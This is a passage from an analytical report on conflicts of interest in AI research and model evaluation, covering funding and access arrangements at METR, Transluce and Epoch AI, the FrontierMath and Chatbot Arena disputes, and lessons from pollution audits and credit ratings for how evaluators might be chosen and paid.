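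The coalition also complains about philanthropy. Its members say that funders with close links to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate as other money becomes scarcer, and that these funders prefer research on distant existential dangers to research on present harms such as biased decisions and job losses. The complaint rests on researchers' own accounts, not a count of grants, and people who study present harms have a stake in it. If they are right, the resulting selection effect in favour of AI safety research deserves the same scrutiny as one in favour of AI companies. The coalition also blames the US government, which has cut research funding and made other funders afraid of lawsuits.

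Researchers who collaborate with companies point out that companies have data and talent that universities lack, and that many advances in language processing came from joint work. Critics partly agree. Bak-Coleman and colleagues oppose a complete firewall between companies and academics because collaboration gives academics data they could not otherwise get, and some of Bo and colleagues' interviewees who distrusted company research still wanted closer cooperation. The argument for collaboration is convincing when the alternative is no study at all, but less so when a company could hand over the same data without choosing the researchers or approving the design.

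### What authors have to declare

Conferences matter more than journals in much of computer science, and their disclosure rules can be weaker. Bosten and Kleinberg found in 2025 that the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs the main language-processing venues, did not require authors to state their conflicts of interest, though the same people have to do so when they publish in academic journals. They suggest adding a statement or a checkbox to the submission form, which would take almost no effort. In August 2026, Bo and colleagues were still recommending disclosure requirements at journals and conferences.

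Requiring disclosure doesn't guarantee it. Meta's research blog names more than 1,000 people who have received its awards or fellowships, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues found only 472 papers by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's funding. Comparing people with papers cannot show how many authors didn't disclose funding. More tellingly, the researchers found authors who reported company funding and then declared no competing interests. The researchers attribute this to the habits of the field, not to deceit.

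Undisclosed ties matter most in papers that advise governments. Casper and colleagues criticised the article on "evidence-based" AI policy for omitting authors' company ties. A note added to the article in October 2024 acknowledged that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but it didn't name the companies. A legislator couldn't tell from the note whether an author's company would have to obey the rules under discussion. The article could still be right about how much evidence lawmakers should demand.

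Abdalla and Abdalla found 17 opinion pieces in *Nature* and *Science* on the social effects of AI, and 10 had an author with a past financial tie to a large technology company. In September 2026 the United Nations acknowledged conflicts of interest on its AI panel, after Byline Times investigated members' links with people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, 2026, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest*). Neither case shows that these ties changed anyone's advice.

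Critics disagree about whether disclosure is enough. Bak-Coleman and colleagues would keep collaborations but add penalties for authors who hide ties, independent ethics review and perhaps a register of studies, so that outsiders could see how many go unpublished. Abdalla and Abdalla think disclosure merely reveals that a problem exists, and want to end or sharply limit financial relationships between companies and academics. They also want laws that force companies to open their systems to independent researchers. Without such laws, a strict separation would cut these researchers off from many systems and could leave companies as the only ones able to study their own products.

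### Whether funded papers reach friendlier conclusions

No published study appears to have tested whether company-funded AI papers reach more favourable conclusions than independent papers on the same questions. The nearest research measures other things, such as citations, topics or, in *What Limits Us?* (2026), the limitations that authors report. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) says he is mapping funding and career links in academic research, but a map of those links would not show whether funded papers reach different conclusions. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* alleges that Meta has funded research that gives a more benign view of Instagram. A watchdog can find favourable studies in almost any field, so it would need to compare them with studies the company did not fund.

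Nutrition researchers have made this kind of comparison. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* reports that studies with meat industry ties were 16 times more likely to favour meat products than independent studies. That figure is probably an odds ratio. If so, and if 30% of independent studies favoured meat products, about 87% of studies with industry ties would too.

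A similar test for AI looks feasible. If half of independent papers were favourable and the gap were as large as in drug trials, a researcher would need roughly 200 papers with company ties and 200 without for a good chance of detecting it. Bosten and Kleinberg have published a dataset with thousands of each, although most don't assess a product and would have to be excluded. They also suggest comparing researchers' work before and after they join a company, which would help to show whether the ties change researchers or companies hire people who already agree with them.

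Even a careful comparison would miss unpublished results. Four people told WIRED that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's possible harm to the economy, and that this contributed to at least two departures from its economic research team (beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*). OpenAI says it only widened the team's scope. The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell who is right. If the sources are right, OpenAI's published papers would look more favourable than its research as a whole.

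OpenAI at least designed its newest grants with this problem in mind. In September 2026 it offered $5 million for research on how generative AI affects people aged 13 to 17, three weeks after announcing a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. Reviewers score proposals partly on whether the findings would be trustworthy even if unfavourable to AI companies, according to SmarterArticles' *The Experiment Already Running* (2026). This could protect researchers from pressure to soften a result, but OpenAI still set the subject and the criteria. With awards of up to $1 million, the money might support as few as five projects, far too few to reveal a bias of the size found in drug trials.

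## Who pays, equips and employs the people who test AI models

People who test unreleased frontier models need the developer's permission to use them. If the developer refuses, they can't switch to another subject, as an academic usually can. They also need a great deal of computing and money for salaries. A developer that supplies access, computing or money for salaries has some leverage over an evaluator, even if it never pays the evaluator a fee.

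### Where the money comes from

Taxpayers fund the UK AI Security Institute. METR gets most of its income from donations. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, people at the trading firm Jane Street, and the AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office.

The nonprofit evaluator Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, according to its *Independence and Transparency Policy*. These donations had no conditions on their use, and the companies themselves gave nothing. Transluce may also charge developers for evaluations. It had not done so when it last updated the policy, and it promises to disclose any paid work.

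Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress and builds tests of mathematical ability, accepts money from AI companies, according to Transformer's March 2026 article *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* It also relies heavily on Coefficient Giving, a grantmaker formerly called Open Philanthropy, which Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, set up to give away their fortune. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists Coefficient grants totaling at least $34.6 million since March 2025, including $22.7 million in October 2026.

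Commercial testers charge fees, and in September 2026 Anthropic hired the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each firm expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. Anthropic's share would average $200 million a year, about twice what METR and the British and American government testers spend together. This is an issuer-pays arrangement, in which the company being evaluated pays the evaluator. Stanciuc's *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026) points out that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI, so it has its own reason to want customers to trust the models.

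| Evaluator | Main income | Money or free services from AI developers and their staff |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Donations | Free use of models; no company money, no donations from frontier company employees |
| Transluce | Donations | 38% of 2025 revenue from Anthropic and OpenAI employees |
| Epoch AI | Donations, many from Coefficient Giving | Accepts company money |
| UK AI Security Institute | British taxpayers | Access to unreleased models |
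| Accenture | Fees from clients | Anthropic pays for the evaluation |

### METR's rules about money

METR takes no money from AI companies, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have all let it examine how they use AI internally. Its rules on donations have become stricter. In an earlier appeal for funds, METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026 it had told Transformer that it refused money from AI company executives and from anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that in practice it was usually stricter still. METR now says on its website that it accepts no donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

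The change matters more now that METR is much richer. In August 2026, METR announced in its *Updates* that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. The old limit would have allowed up to $35 million of that to come from people whose savings might be in AI company shares.

METR still accepts large numbers of free tokens, the units of text in which developers sell the use of their models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that tokens are the companies' main product, so accepting them is much like accepting cash. Gyges is right about their value, but METR has $71 million in commitments and could probably pay for a good deal of ordinary use if a developer withdrew the free tokens. It depends on developers mostly for access to unreleased models and internal records, which it can't buy unless they agree to sell.

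Gyges also looks at where METR's donors got their money. METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that was funded by Coefficient Giving. Gyges describes Coefficient's main funders as investors in Anthropic. Holden Karnofsky, who used to run Coefficient, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that Coefficient gave RAND the money on the understanding that it would reach METR, but admits having no proof. If the suspicion is correct, it would show that Coefficient wanted METR to have the money, but not that Anthropic gained anything by it.

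### Who decides what evaluators may see and publish

METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on the abilities of particular models. Developers took part in 12 of them, including every report on an American model. The other three cover DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The British government also set up its AI Security Institute to test models that companies share voluntarily.

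Developers have attached very different conditions to this access. In early 2026 four companies gave METR their most capable internal models and a wide range of private information for a joint pilot study. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but a footnote in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the compromises involved. Any company could have left the study without the public knowing. Companies could remove private information, and METR set a fairly high bar for objecting. METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relationships with the companies.

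Leaving out weak and marginal claims is good editing, but an evaluator who depends on a company's goodwill has to decide which claims those are, and nobody outside can check those decisions.

A few months later, OpenAI had more control over METR's evaluation of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published summary. Both sides informally understood that this review was only a check for confidential information, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions because of the review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that relied on private information. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, and had explained in an earlier note that it never meant to claim it had audited anyone.

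In October 2026 Anthropic went further than any of these arrangements, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR would have access similar to an employee's. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) puts the team at six people, about a sixth of METR's staff if Gyges's figure of 35 is right. Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require METR to remove sensitive details.

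Anthropic used that power heavily in the assessment METR published three weeks later, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, since such details would be valuable to a rival. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and to tell readers how much was missing, which a stricter contract would not have allowed, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust.

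Staff who know the most about a company may be unable to speak freely about it. METR tells its employees to comment on AI developers using only public information and to avoid sweeping statements about them, except in official communications. The rule exists to prevent leaks, and developers would be unlikely to share secrets without one. But it also means a worried METR researcher can't simply tell a journalist that one company is far more careless than the rest.

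A developer can also limit an evaluation by allowing little time for it. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it gave access to the model to Apollo Research, a London-based evaluator that looks for signs of deception in AI models. Apollo decided not to issue a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take too long, according to the official documentation that miclchen quotes in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo was able to decline, and Anthropic disclosed that it had, but an evaluator that needed the next contract might have issued a less thorough assessment instead.

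*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes authority over the design of a test from authority over the money, computing and models needed to run it. It counts a grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as the grant lasts, but free credits as only partly the evaluator's, because the provider can withdraw them. In the 12 African evaluation projects studied, evaluators who designed the tests but did not control the resources were at most partially independent. The sample is small and the researchers classified the projects themselves, but the distinction fits METR well. METR chooses its own methods and has its own money, but the developers still control the models.

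METR has still criticized AI companies. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review finding that Anthropic's report on the risks of automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and in October it published weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. These findings are evidence against the idea that METR stays silent in exchange for access, although they can't show what it would have published if it had no relationships to protect.

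### People who move between companies, funders and evaluators

Few people know how to test a frontier model, and many of them have worked for a company that builds one. METR says it has to compete with AI companies for researchers. The UK AI Security Institute recruits from the same group of people. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist.

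In November 2026 Bak-Coleman mapped the careers and funding behind the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations that includes METR and Transluce. Rajiv Dattani, for example, METR's former chief operating officer, sits on its board and was a founding adviser to Transluce. Page Hedley, who runs the evaluator Guidelight, advised OpenAI on policy and ethics, then directed AI grants at Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors. Many of the organisations also have links to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good and that took an early interest in the dangers of AI. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators over those links.

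Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if evaluators had similar ties to BP and Shell. Most people would be suspicious, and reasonably so. But ties are only the second rung on the ladder of evidence, and they don't always make someone loyal to a company. Hedley had worked for OpenAI, yet in 2025 he helped to organise an open letter against its plan to restructure itself.

Friendships may matter as much as jobs to an evaluator's independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. Gyges argues that the rules for accountants would disqualify many of METR's staff from assessing Anthropic, since an accountant can't audit someone they have lived with or dated. Gyges names no METR evaluator in that position. METR's own policy requires staff on a risk assessment to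 write down their possible conflicts in full and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. The test is sensible, but METR's staff apply it themselves.

Shares are easier to deal with than friendships. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that evaluators who once worked for AI companies may still hold shares they cannot sell, and that others may hope for a job at a company they are assessing. Anthropic now says its evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company, but the hope of a future job is harder to rule out. The study of American patent examiners suggests that such hopes can change decisions, but nobody appears to have tested this among AI evaluators.

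### How OpenAI paid for FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a benchmark, or standard set of problems for comparing AI models. Professional mathematicians wrote very difficult mathematics problems for it, and the best models at the time solved fewer than 2% of them. Epoch kept nearly all the problems secret, because a model trained on the answers can score well without being good at mathematics.

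On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored about 25% on Epoch's benchmark. Epoch revised its paper on the benchmark the same day to thank OpenAI for its support. It emerged over the following weeks that OpenAI had commissioned the problems and had access to a large share of them and their solutions. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known this, and some said they might not have contributed if they had.

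Epoch's associate director, Tamay Besiroglu, admitted that the institute had made a mistake. Its contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the time of o3's launch, and he said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors sooner. He also said that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train models on the problems, and that Epoch was holding some material back so it could check results itself. Nat McAleese, a researcher at OpenAI, said the company had not used the benchmark to train o3 or guide its development.

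Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, thought OpenAI's score was genuine but said that Epoch could not vouch for it until it ran its own test. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the public model was different from the one OpenAI had announced in December, OpenAI had probably used more computing power for its own test, and Epoch had changed the problem set.

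There is good evidence of a serious conflict of interest and late disclosure, but no good evidence that OpenAI misused the problems. The secrecy still did harm. For several weeks, people who read that o3 had scored 25% on an independent benchmark didn't know about the conflict, which would have affected how much they trusted the score. Rival developers had also been competing on a test that OpenAI could study in advance.

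Even if OpenAI kept a verbal promise not to train on the problems, it would still have had that advantage, because a company can use a benchmark to choose between versions of a model without training on the questions. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this with o3, but the second dispute was about this kind of selection.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous AI models a question and vote for the better answer. LMArena, the group that runs it, began at the University of California, Berkeley, and turns millions of votes into a ranking. Developers advertise high places in the ranking, and investors and customers take notice.

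In April 2025 Shivalika Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a study of how the ranking worked. They found that a few large developers could test many versions of a model privately and then make public only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing its Llama 4 models.

Private testing can raise a score even if no version is better than the others. If luck in the voting typically moves a score up or down by about 10 points (a standard deviation of 10), the luckiest of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. A developer that tests only one version gets no such boost.

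Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data from the Arena, while the developers of 83 models with downloadable weights had together received less than 30%. Data on what users ask and which answers they prefer helps a developer train a model that does well on the Arena, whether or not the model becomes more useful elsewhere.

LMArena replied that the study contained factual errors and misleading claims. It said any developer could submit models for private testing, so a company that submitted more was not receiving special treatment. It also said it published scores only for models that companies released, to stop companies from simply reporting their best score from testing.

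The last point is weaker than it sounds, because a company can release whichever version scored best. New votes after the release should correct some of the luck in that score, but the developer may already have received the publicity. LMArena has a better argument if the versions differed in quality, since testing several and releasing the best is ordinary product development. But an open invitation doesn't help a small laboratory that can't afford to build 27 versions. LMArena accepted one of the study's suggestions and said it would change how it selects models for users to compare.

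Several of the paper's authors worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the same ranking, so they also had a conflict of interest. But LMArena defended the private testing and did not deny it, so that claim doesn't depend on the authors' word alone.

A month after the study appeared, LMArena raised $100 million in a round co-led by Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that also owns shares in OpenAI. Chatbot Arena measures what users like, not safety, so a misleading score there is unlikely by itself to lead to the release of a dangerous model. A safety evaluator that let developers test privately and choose which scores to publish would have the same weakness, and its misleading scores could do more harm.

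### When company shares become charitable money

Anthropic's seven founders have all pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. In March 2026 Transformer, which receives most of its own funding from Coefficient Giving, worked out how much this might be. Forbes had estimated that each founder owned about 1.8% of the company, which investors then valued at $380 billion. Each founder's pledge would therefore be worth

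0.018 × $380 billion × 0.8 ≈ $5.5 billion,

and all seven together about $38 billion. Transformer's own total, after rounding, is $37.8 billion, nearly ten times what Coefficient had given away in its whole history.

At the $1.5 trillion valuation of November 2026, the same calculation gives $21.6 billion for each founder and $151 billion for all seven. These figures are somewhat too high, because issuing new shares reduces the percentage that existing owners hold. Accounting for the $117.6 billion of new shares that Anthropic sold in November lowers the total to about $139 billion, and including the investment it took earlier in the year would lower it further. Anthropic's employees add to this. In February the company let current and former staff sell up to $6 billion of shares, and many of them have probably promised at least 10% of their income to charity.

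Much of this money may never reach an AI evaluator. Nobody can force the donors to keep their promises, the share price could collapse, and a lot of the money would go to causes such as malaria prevention. But if only 5% of $139 billion went to AI safety over ten years, that would be about $700 million a year, roughly seven times what METR and the British and American government testers spend together.

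Some people fear that evaluators will come to depend on this money. Karnofsky himself has written that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the kinds of nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims. The donations will most likely favour groups that want testing and safeguards rather than a halt to AI development, because people who chose to work at Anthropic probably share that preference. Transformer expects groups such as PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt, to receive little of the money. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's American branch, has already accused Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. She has a stake in the matter, and Coefficient could have other reasons for refusing.

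A more direct conflict exists as long as donors hold their wealth in Anthropic shares, because the size of their future gifts depends on the share price. If an alarming report on Claude cut the price by 5%, the founders' pledges would lose about $7 billion in value. An evaluator counting on some of that money would have a financial reason to hope the report was wrong. Donors could remove most of this problem by selling the shares first and giving several years' funding at once.

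The alternatives to funding evaluators with gifts from AI developers' employees have problems too. Governments spend little on evaluation, and a developer that pays fees can stop paying them. A developer at least can't cancel an unrestricted gift from one of its employees. Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and harsh critic of effective altruism, would still welcome gifts from Anthropic's staff aimed at improving their own industry, because they understand it.

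AI safety already depends heavily on one donor. Coefficient Giving acknowledged in October 2025 that it held "a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropic funding" and asked other funders to correct its blind spots. Money from Anthropic's staff could help do that if the donors decided for themselves where to give. If they leave those decisions to Coefficient, which invites gifts from people who want to give more than $250,000 a year, their donations will increase funding without correcting the blind spots.

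Evaluators can also refuse the money, as METR does. In March, Transformer found that FAR AI and the Center for AI Safety, two nonprofits that do safety research, had no published policy on gifts from employees of frontier companies. Transluce accepts such gifts and publishes the percentages, so someone could at least check whether its reports are gentler on Anthropic and OpenAI than on developers whose staff give it nothing.

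METR's refusal may not cover money that arrives indirectly. Its donors include the Astralis Foundation and funds run by Longview Philanthropy, and Transformer expects both organisations to receive donations from Anthropic employees. METR's rule would stop an employee from telling Longview to pass a gift on to METR, but as worded, it doesn't clearly stop Longview from choosing METR itself and giving it the same employee's money. METR could close this gap by asking its larger donors how much of their money comes from people at AI companies, and publishing the answers.

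## Whether changing who pays the auditor changes the findings

An evaluator such as METR can refuse money from the companies it tests, but those companies still decide which evaluators get access. A government could take that decision away from them. No government appears to have done so for frontier AI, but the Indian state of Gujarat tried it with pollution auditors in a randomised experiment.

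### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times, measure the pollutants in its wastewater and boiler smoke, and report to the state regulator. The written safeguards looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, and a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for filing false reports.

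Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that regulators, auditors and plants all considered the audits unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, but proper sampling at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors must have skipped measurements and made up the numbers.

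Working with the regulator, Duflo's team took all 473 eligible plants around the state's two largest cities and drew lots to put 233 of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 kept the old system. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund, which the researchers had raised for the study, paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees per plant.
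- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' measurements, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the fund paid the more accurate half of the auditors 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The engineers also repeated measurements at some plants under the old rules. Auditors had reported only 7% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, but the engineers found 59% above it. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors under the old rules falsely reported 29% of readings as legal. The new rules cut that share by about 80%, to roughly 5%.

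In the second year, 15 audit firms worked under both sets of rules. They reported more pollution at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, almost entirely in wastewater, though a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference. Capping the most extreme readings reduces the drop to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the plants that cleaned up were the dirtiest ones, which faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits seem to have changed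 what plants did only where a bad result was likely to bring a severe penalty.

### Which change made the difference

The experiment can't show how much of this came from changing who paid. Every plant in the new group got all the changes at once, because the sample was too small to test each one separately.

There is weaker evidence on two of the four changes, the accuracy bonuses and the repeat checks. Reported pollution at plants under the new rules rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when auditors began to be paid for accuracy. That suggests the bonuses helped, but the researchers did not assign them at random, and the number of audit firms working under the new rules rose from 18 to 27 at the same time. Repeat checks probably mattered too. Auditors reported more accurately at plants under the old rules if the engineers had recently rechecked one of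 their clients, although Duflo and colleagues treat this finding as tentative.

No comparable evidence isolates the effect of random assignment or of the central fund. Duflo's team argue that the changes depended on one another. Auditors who earned more but faced no checks could keep the extra money without auditing any better. If they faced checks but still relied on plants for work, they would still benefit from a reputation for leniency. And a central fund would achieve little if plants could still pick a lenient auditor.

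Gujarat later kept random assignment but made the plants pay again. Since 2015, software has assigned auditors across the state and plants have paid a fixed price, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a case study by J-PAL, the research network behind the experiment. A plant has little leverage over an auditor when it can't choose the auditor or change the price, so this may work nearly as well as a central fund. But J-PAL gives no figures on the accuracy of audits since then.

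### Credit ratings and company accounts

Credit-rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Under the issuer-pays model, the company selling a bond pays for the rating and investors read it for free. The company wants a high rating because it can then borrow more cheaply, and if one agency rates the bond too low for its liking, it can try another. This practice, called rating shopping, misleads investors even if every agency is honest. Suppose three agencies each independently have a one in five chance of rating a bond too high by mistake. The chance that at least one of them does so is 49%, and the company can use that rating. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) describe banks shopping for top ratings on packages of risky mortgages before the 2008 financial crisis.

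Strobl and Xia (2011), cited by Duflo and colleagues, come closest to testing the effect of payment itself. They compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency seemed to have more business at stake, as the earlier calculation about contract renewals would predict.

Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, tested whether more competition between agencies improves ratings. They used the growth of Fitch, which challenged the two dominant agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P). In the typical industry, Fitch's share of corporate bond ratings rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007, but it grew much faster in some industries than in others. Where Fitch's share grew more, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings, and those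 ratings matched bond prices less well.

The ratings also became worse at predicting which companies would default. One version of the analysis compared companies that S&P rated as risky with those it rated as safe. In industries where Fitch had a small share, the risky companies were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years. Where Fitch had a large share, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

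Becker and Milbourn suggest that agencies protect their reputations partly to secure future profits, so they have less reason to be careful when a competitor is likely to take some of them. Rating shopping is a less likely explanation here, because Moody's and S&P rated nearly every bond that Fitch did. Company accounts predicted defaults just as well in the industries where Fitch grew fastest, so the explanation probably isn't that defaults there were harder to predict anyway.

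Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute part of the finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, they accounted for unobserved differences between industries and found no link between Fitch's market share and how high ratings were. This doesn't overturn the result on defaults, but it means competition isn't a proven cause of inflated ratings. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality*, a study of government debt, suggests that a newer entrant, DBRS, rated leniently to win business and that pressure from regulators weakened the incentive to do so. Anyone who wants AI certifiers to compete for developers' business should at least not assume that competition will make them stricter.

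Financial auditing relies more on supervision than on changing who pays. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. The act created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that decides who may audit public companies, inspects some of their work and can fine them. Auditors may not sell certain other services to the companies they audit, since a lucrative consulting contract could make them reluctant to upset the client. The lead partner on an audit must step aside after five years, but the firm can stay. Congress declined to require companies to change audit firms regularly, though three former heads of the SEC wanted this.

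Under these rules, a company can still hire and pay its own auditor. It is hard to tell how much the rules have improved audits, because they took effect together and applied to all public companies. Rotation may not help much, since Gujarat already limited audit firms to three years at a plant and still got false readings on a large scale. A firm that expects to lose a client within three years still benefits from being known as lenient when it seeks the next one.

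### A simulated evaluator for hire

*The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) simulates what might happen if an AI evaluator became a business serving the developers it scores. The model has six developers, one evaluator, a regulator, funders, a media outlet and 51 groups of customers, and runs for 40 simulated months. In the "evaluator capture" version, developers pay a fee to submit up to 12 versions of a model each month and keep the best score. Paying developers also learn early roughly how a new benchmark weights different skills. Some have rich parent companies that cover the fees.

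Dave's team ran this version 30 times with simulated organisations that followed fixed rules, and twice with language models making the decisions for developers, funders and the regulator. The effects were small and not always consistent. Market concentration, measured on a standard index that runs up to 1, rose by 0.041 in the rule-based runs, which could easily be chance, and fell by 0.029 in the two language-model runs. Developers in those two runs also spent about one percentage point less of their budgets on safety, and the gap between benchmark scores and customers' satisfaction widened by about 0.01.

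Dave and colleagues call the simulation a hypothesis generator, and it can't support stronger conclusions. They set the strength of early access high enough for its effect to show above the random variation between runs, and they removed the usual delay in reporting scores, which made it easier for repeated submissions to inflate them. The simulation also doesn't include an evaluator softening findings to please a client. Its evaluator sells extra attempts and advance information, which is closer to the complaints about Chatbot Arena than to a safety evaluator hiding bad news. One hypothesis to test is that selling these services raises scores faster than it improves the product.

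### Who would choose AI evaluators

Most proposals for independent AI evaluation would change the terms between a developer and its evaluator, but few would stop the developer from choosing its evaluator. The most modest is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independent evaluation. As Dave and colleagues summarise them, these cover access to models, pay that depends on the findings, and when evaluators should step aside. The conditions could help an evaluator turn down a bad contract, but they don't stop the developer from choosing someone else next time.

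Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want auditors to examine whole companies, including their security and how they make safety decisions, and not only individual models. They propose standard contract terms to prevent companies from shopping for lenient auditors, compulsory disclosure of financial ties, and a waiting period for people moving between auditors and developers. A body modelled on the PCAOB would set standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Their co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, who could gain work if the proposal succeeds.

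American lawmakers have favoured licensing evaluators, and they call the licensed ones independent verification organisations (IVOs). Kalkar and colleagues, some of whom also work for organisations that could benefit, list the laws and bills so far. California passed a law in September 2026 under which a state agency will designate IVOs, but no developer has to use one. Illinois went further in July, requiring large frontier developers to undergo yearly audits from 2028. The law names no body to approve the auditors, who must be competent and "financially independent" of frontier companies. How Illinois interprets that phrase will matter a great deal, because an auditor that depends on a developer's fees is not financially independent in any ordinary sense. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require assessments every six months by organisations that the Department of Commerce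 licenses.

A licence keeps out incompetent evaluators, but a developer can still shop among those that have one. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates.

Kalkar's team proposes a pooled fund to deal with this. The law would require developers to pay fees into it, and a separate administrator would choose and pay an evaluator for each job. Neither developers nor evaluators would have a say in running the fund. An oversight body would decide which evaluators qualified, inspect a sample of their work and remove those who did poor work. The fund would also keep a reserve for repeating tests, and nobody who had paid in or carried out the original test could veto its use. Charging companies without letting them choose who assesses them is established practice in drug regulation, where companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews since 1992 but don't pick their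 reviewers.

The table compares these arrangements. Where a proposal doesn't cover a point, the table shows what would probably happen by default, or a dash if that is unclear.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can dismiss the evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEF-1 | The developer | The developer or donors | – | The developer |
| Brundage and colleagues' audits | The developer, under standard terms | The developer, until someone finds a better model | Directors, executives and sometimes regulators see everything; the public may see a summary | The developer; the accrediting body could also disqualify an auditor |
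| Licensed IVOs | The developer, from those with a licence | The developer | Depends on the law | The developer; the licensing body might also withdraw the licence |
| Kalkar and colleagues' pooled fund | The fund's administrator | Developers, through compulsory fees | The developer and the oversight body see everything; the public sees a short statement | The administrator or the oversight body |

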